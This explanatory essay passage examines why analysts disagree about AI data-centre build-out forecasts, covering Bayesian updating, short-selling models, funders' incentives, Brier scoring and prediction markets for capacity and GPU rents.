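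The result depends on how people treat outcomes they consider very unlikely, so analysts need not always disagree. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement breaks down if the probabilities people assign fall slowly as outcomes become more extreme, as in a Pareto distribution, but survives if they fall fast, as in a normal distribution. Opinions can also converge for a long time before they separate, so a few years of convergence would not prove that a dispute was ending.

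Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a good sign can lose its meaning when there is too much of it. A university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with five articles in it, but will start to doubt the description of the journal if the candidate has 2,000. The same may be true of token counts. A modest rise suggests that people find AI useful, but Google's 330-fold rise in two years led sceptics to ask what the company was counting.

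In this model, people who disagree about the underlying question still come to agree about future signals. The bull and bear above would both expect good news in 60% of future quarters. Something similar seems to be happening with AI revenue. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) describes a comparison of several separate estimates, which all found that companies need $2.4–3.0 trillion a year of additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending, five to six times what they make now. Bernstein and Cummings call AI a bubble, though they accept that companies may eventually earn that much. The economist Nouriel Roubini argued the opposite in a December article, which RealClearPolitics' *The AI Boom Is Not a Bubble* (2026) summarised as saying that the risk had been "vastly exaggerated".

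### Why a missed forecast changes few minds

A forecast of AI revenue also depends on assumptions about power, chips and construction. When it fails, the forecaster can blame one of these, and may be right to. Suppose a bull thinks there is an 80% chance that demand is strong and, independently, a 70% chance that power will arrive on time. The bull forecasts that revenue will double, which happens only if both are true. Revenue doesn't double. The chance that demand is strong is now:

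(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 55%

That is a substantial fall, but if the bull had given timely power only a 30% chance, the same miss would have lowered the 80% to just 74%, because late power would have been the likelier explanation. A missed forecast is weaker evidence about demand when the side assumption is less secure. A bear who expects rents to fall when large sites open can likewise blame late openings if rents don't fall.

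Forecasters can make misses harder to excuse by publishing a separate forecast for the assumption their prediction depends on. An optimistic analyst might give a 30% chance that 40 GW of capacity opens in 2027, and an 80% chance that revenue doubles if it does. If the capacity opens and revenue stays flat, the analyst can't blame power delays for the miss.

Forecasts without dates are also hard to test. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reports that staff at the European Central Bank consider a market correction likely but say that nobody can know when it will come. That may accurately reflect what they know, but because a correction could always come later, their forecast can be confirmed but never proved wrong.

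Forecasters also revise their forecasts long before the target year. BloombergNEF replaced its 2035 figure twice in fifteen months, and few people will remember the first one by 2035. But the revisions themselves can be checked earlier. A forecaster who expects the next edition to be higher should raise the current one, so the direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be about as hard to predict as a coin toss. Two increases in a row would occur by chance a quarter of the time, but five in a row would occur only 3% of the time, so a run that long would suggest that the forecaster reacts too slowly to new information.

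A forecast can also change the outcome. London Economics International notes that utilities base their plans for power plants, and sometimes gas pipelines, on their projections of data-centre demand. If a utility builds plants because it expects data centres, developers may come because it has power to sell, and the forecast will look accurate. High forecasts can raise electricity prices and provoke local opposition, which would reduce construction. A forecast of a glut could discourage lenders and so prevent the glut. In each case, nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast.

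### Why market prices don't settle it

Investors who think the forecasts are wrong can bet against them, so share prices might be expected to reveal the best-informed view. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that this fails when pessimists can't sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Pessimists then stay out of the market, and the price reflects the views of optimists. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, set out Miller's argument in a simple model. Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly on both sides of an average. When the spread is at least as large as the discount that investors want for bearing risk:

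price = average estimate + spread − 2 × √(spread × risk discount)

Suppose the average estimate is $100 and the risk discount is $5. If investors can sell short, the price is $95 however much they disagree, but if they can't, the price rises with disagreement.

| Range of investors' estimates | Price with short selling | Price without short selling |
|---|---|---|
| $95–105 | $95 | $95 |
| $80–120 | $95 | $100 |
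| $55–145 | $95 | $115 |

The average opinion is the same in every row, so a price of $115 shows that investors disagree widely, not that most of them are optimistic.

*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) showed that the price of a share can exceed what even the most optimistic investor thinks it is worth. In the paper's example, a share pays a dividend of either zero or one each period, and two groups of investors disagree about when dividends are likely.

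| | Value to group 1 of holding forever | Value to group 2 of holding forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a period with no dividend | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| After a period with a dividend | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

Group 2 values the share more highly in both cases, but group 1 still buys it after a period with no dividend, planning to resell it. At that point group 1 thinks a dividend is more likely to come next than group 2 does, and knows that group 2 will pay a high price once one comes. Group 2 is also willing to pay more because it can sell back to group 1 later. The price after a period with no dividend is therefore 27% above the highest value that either group puts on the dividends themselves. In the same way, someone who doubts that data centres will be profitable might buy shares in their owners before a quarterly report that other investors are likely to welcome.

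Both models assume that investors cannot sell shares short, but investors can short Nvidia and the large hyperscalers. The evidence on Miller's prediction is also mixed. His argument implies that shares on which analysts disagree more are overpriced and should earn lower returns, but *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found that such shares later earned higher returns.

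A short seller can be right and still run out of money before the price falls. July 2026 showed how an optimist can also run out of money too soon. South Korea's main share index fell by a record 33%, led by makers of memory chips for AI. Situational Awareness, an AI investment fund that had borrowed heavily, lost 67% and had to sell most of its shares. Yet Armani reports that GPU rents reached their highs late that month. The crash was therefore poor evidence about demand, since customers were paying more for computing while the share prices of data-centre suppliers fell sharply.

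### Who pays for the forecasts

Some sponsors and sellers of forecasts would gain from high figures and others from low ones. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, argued that national data showed no explosive growth in electricity demand. They discussed efficiency gains at length and rejected the claim that greater efficiency always raises consumption. Nvidia paid for the report. Koomey also disclosed that AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, the software company Cadence and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had funded other work of his.

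Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has a reason to fund scepticism about AI's growth. It benefits from high forecasts of chip sales but also from low forecasts of electricity use, because regulators and neighbours are less likely to object to data centres that need little power.

Koomey and colleagues were right that US electricity use fell between 2022 and 2023, but their view of future demand looks less secure. They treated as an extreme case an EPRI projection that data centres would use about 8% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI's lowest 2026 scenario is already at 9%, though of a different national total. Other forecasts made without Nvidia's money were also too low, so their Nvidia funding doesn't explain the error.

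The Southern Environmental Law Center, which commissioned the London Economics study, had a reason to welcome low forecasts, since high ones justify new gas plants and pipelines. London Economics probably underestimated chip production, an error that favoured its client. But its evidence of duplicate requests and its point that utilities "do not have an incentive to be very skeptical" of requests hold up regardless of who paid for the study. If a utility finances half of a $10 billion plant with shareholders' money and regulators allow a 10% return on that money, the shareholders earn about $500 million in the first year.

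Firms that publish analysis also have something to sell. In the article defending their forecast for 2027, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues repeatedly invite readers to buy SemiAnalysis's data-centre model. Zitron opens his article on unused chips by offering a premium newsletter for $70 a year, which includes a "Hater's Guide" to the AI bubble. Banks such as Goldman Sachs earn fees when clients trade shares or borrow to build. Armani works for Dune, which sells the prediction-market data used in Armani's article.

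The forecasts that readers see can be biased even if every analyst is honest. Suppose five consultants estimate US capacity in 2030 at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 GW. If a chip company publicises the highest figure and an opponent of new power plants publicises the lowest, readers see only those two and miss the three in between.

Incentives can also make a published forecast no more informative than the weak signals in the earlier example. Suppose a firm with optimistic customers publishes a bullish report 90% of the time if the build-out will pay off and 80% of the time if it won't. A bullish report then multiplies the odds that it will pay off by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or only 1.125. A bearish report multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.20, which halves them. Forecasts are therefore most informative when they contradict what the forecaster's customers or sponsors want to hear.

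### How to write a forecast that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it specifies a quantity, its scope, a date, the source that will be used to check it, and probabilities. Goldman Sachs specifies the first three in its forecast that US data centres' power demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. But no official source measures that demand yet, and without probabilities it is unclear whether an outcome of 55 GW in 2027 would be a small miss or a serious one.

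The dispute between SemiAnalysis and Brad Gerstner over new capacity in 2027, 43 GW or 25 GW, could become a proper test.

| Element | A version that both sides could accept |
|---|---|
| Quantity | IT capacity of data centres that receive power and can run for the first time |
| Scope | Worldwide, all data centres except crypto mines |
| Date | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Source | The average of two trackers' published totals on 31 March 2028, with both trackers named in advance |
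| Probabilities | A percentage for each of four ranges |

The hardest part of making these forecasts testable is choosing a data source to check them against. SemiAnalysis has the most detailed data but is a party to the dispute, while Epoch AI is neutral but tracks only the largest AI sites. Averaging figures from two trackers reduces the influence of either, though both could still miss the same buildings.

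The Brier score is a common way to grade the probabilities. For each range, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, square the result, and add up the squares:

Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The probabilities below are invented, since neither SemiAnalysis nor Gerstner has published any.

| New capacity in 2027 | Bull's probability | Bear's probability | Bull's score if this happens | Bear's score if this happens |
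|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 GW | 5% | 45% | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 25–35 GW | 15% | 35% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 35–45 GW | 40% | 15% | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Over 45 GW | 40% | 5% | 0.55 | 1.25 |

Suppose 30 GW opens. In an argument, the bull could say that Gerstner's 25 GW was too low, and the bear could say that 43 GW was far too high. The scores are less ambiguous:

bull: 0.05² + (0.15 − 1)² + 0.40² + 0.40² ≈ 1.05

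bear: 0.45² + (0.35 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.65

Someone who knew nothing and gave each range 25% would score 0.75. The bear did better than that and the bull did worse.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by overstating or understating their confidence. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 70%, 0.50 from reporting 50%, and 0.60 from claiming to be certain (lower is better). One weakness of the score is that it ignores how far off a forecast is. If 30 GW opens, probability placed on 35–45 GW counts as heavily against a forecaster as the same probability placed on more than 45 GW. Other scoring rules take this distance into account.

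Published probabilities also make the outcome stronger evidence of which forecaster is more reliable. The bear gave 35% to the range that occurred, and the bull gave it 15%. An observer who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour the bear by 35 to 15, or 70% to 30%.

### Tournaments and prediction markets

A few organisations already ask such questions. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) asks how large the biggest data centre planned in the United States by the end of 2030 will be. Forecasters divide their probabilities among six ranges, from under 3,000 MW to 6,000 MW or more. The organisers will take the answer from Epoch AI's database, and they specify the table, the column and the hour at which they will check it.

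The question is precisely worded, but it is about announced capacity. When the question opened, the largest plan was 3,328 MW, for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has 950 MW of IT capacity. A developer could change the answer with a press release, so the result on 18 December will be better evidence of companies' ambitions than of what they can build.

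Looser wording can make a question almost useless. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, examined a question about whether AI capital spending would be pulled back in 2026. The rules didn't count slower growth as a pullback, even a slowdown as sharp as the one the bank UBS projects for 2027, with hyperscalers' spending growth falling from 76% to 25%. But the rules also mentioned project delays, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all abandoned multibillion-dollar sites because of local opposition. Someone reading the rules literally could therefore declare a pullback in a year when spending rose by three-quarters.

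The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, surveys experts every month over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was for AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030. LBNL's forecast implies a similar share, 7.4% with cooling included. The two forecasts may not be independent, because some panellists had probably read LBNL's earlier work. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that LEAP has also asked about the construction of hyperscale data centres.

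The 7% forecast will be difficult to score because nobody measures how much of a data centre's electricity goes to AI. LEAP's question about AI's share of electricity in 2040, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes, has the same problem and will take much longer to resolve.

When no measurement is available, a panel can judge the outcome, but this creates new risks. Discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* revealed an error involving such a question, and the institute revised its report. Forecasters had to predict what the panel would later think, and readers can easily mistake their answers for the probability of the event itself. If forecasters expect 30% of panellists to say that a boom took place, that doesn't mean they think a boom has a 30% chance.

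Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 65 cents on a one-dollar contract suggests a probability of about 65%. Two of the largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on GPU rents. Armani reports that on 17 August 2026, when a B200 GPU rented for $6.17 an hour, Polymarket traders gave a 65% chance that the rent would end the year below $6.00 but only a 5% chance that it would end below $3.50.

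It isn't clear that such prices predict rents well. Denk and Shehdula (2026) set out to test whether prices in early GPU markets predict final rents or mostly follow current ones. A forecast of "B200 rents" could also succeed on one index and fail on another. Both venues use an index from a company called Ornn, while futures that the exchange operator CME planned to launch in October use Silicon Data's. Prices on Kalshi implied that B200 rents rose by nearly 80% between March and August, but Silicon Data's index was slightly lower in October than at its March record.

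Traders have shown little interest in whether the build-out will be profitable. According to Armani, by August they had traded $230 million of contracts on AI companies' valuations across the two venues, but only $124,000 of contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and margins and Broadcom's AI revenue. With so little money at stake, one trader can move the price, and a well-informed person has little reason to spend time correcting it.

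### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Prediction markets become less reliable as the date moves further away. The 2030 contract in Manifold's *Will data centres consume more than 10% of global electricity usage* had only 18 traders and put the chance at 56%. The world uses roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so 10% would be at least 3,000 TWh, more than three times what the IEA expects data centres to use. Manifold's traders use play money, and anyone who corrects the price has to wait until 2030 or later for the reward.

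Real money doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in four years has a 95% chance of paying but trades at 85 cents. A buyer can expect to gain:

(0.95 ÷ 0.85)^(1 ÷ 4) − 1 ≈ 2.8% a year

If a savings account pays 4%, traders have no reason to buy, and a prediction market's price can stay ten percentage points away from the true probability for years. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' deposits, but a forecaster who answers one question about 2030 still has to wait four years for a single score, which is weak evidence of skill.

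Questions that can be answered sooner would help, provided that bulls and bears expect different results. Both sides probably expect the hyperscalers to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, so checking that forecast would do little to settle the disagreement. AI revenue would be a better test. If companies need to multiply it by five or six between 2026 and 2030, it would have to grow by 50–57% a year at a steady rate. The estimates that Bernstein and Cummings cite imply revenue of roughly $0.5 trillion now, which would have to reach about $1.1–1.2 trillion in 2028. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, since another calculation starts from only about $150 billion.

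Committing to probabilities in advance also stops people from deciding later what the news meant. Suppose the bull and the bear choose five questions and agree that each has a 70% chance of a "yes" if the build-out will pay and a 30% chance if it won't. Each "yes" would multiply the odds that it will pay by 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. Five of them would take the bull from 80% to 99.6% and the bear from 20% to 95%. The five signals that each multiplied the odds by only 1.1 left the bear at 29%.

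The five questions would have that effect only if they were nearly independent. A delay in power supplies could lower capacity, chip installations and cloud revenue in the same year, and in that case three wrong answers would provide little more evidence than one. A useful set would therefore cover different years and constraints, and include at least one question about whether customers renew their contracts once computing is no longer scarce.
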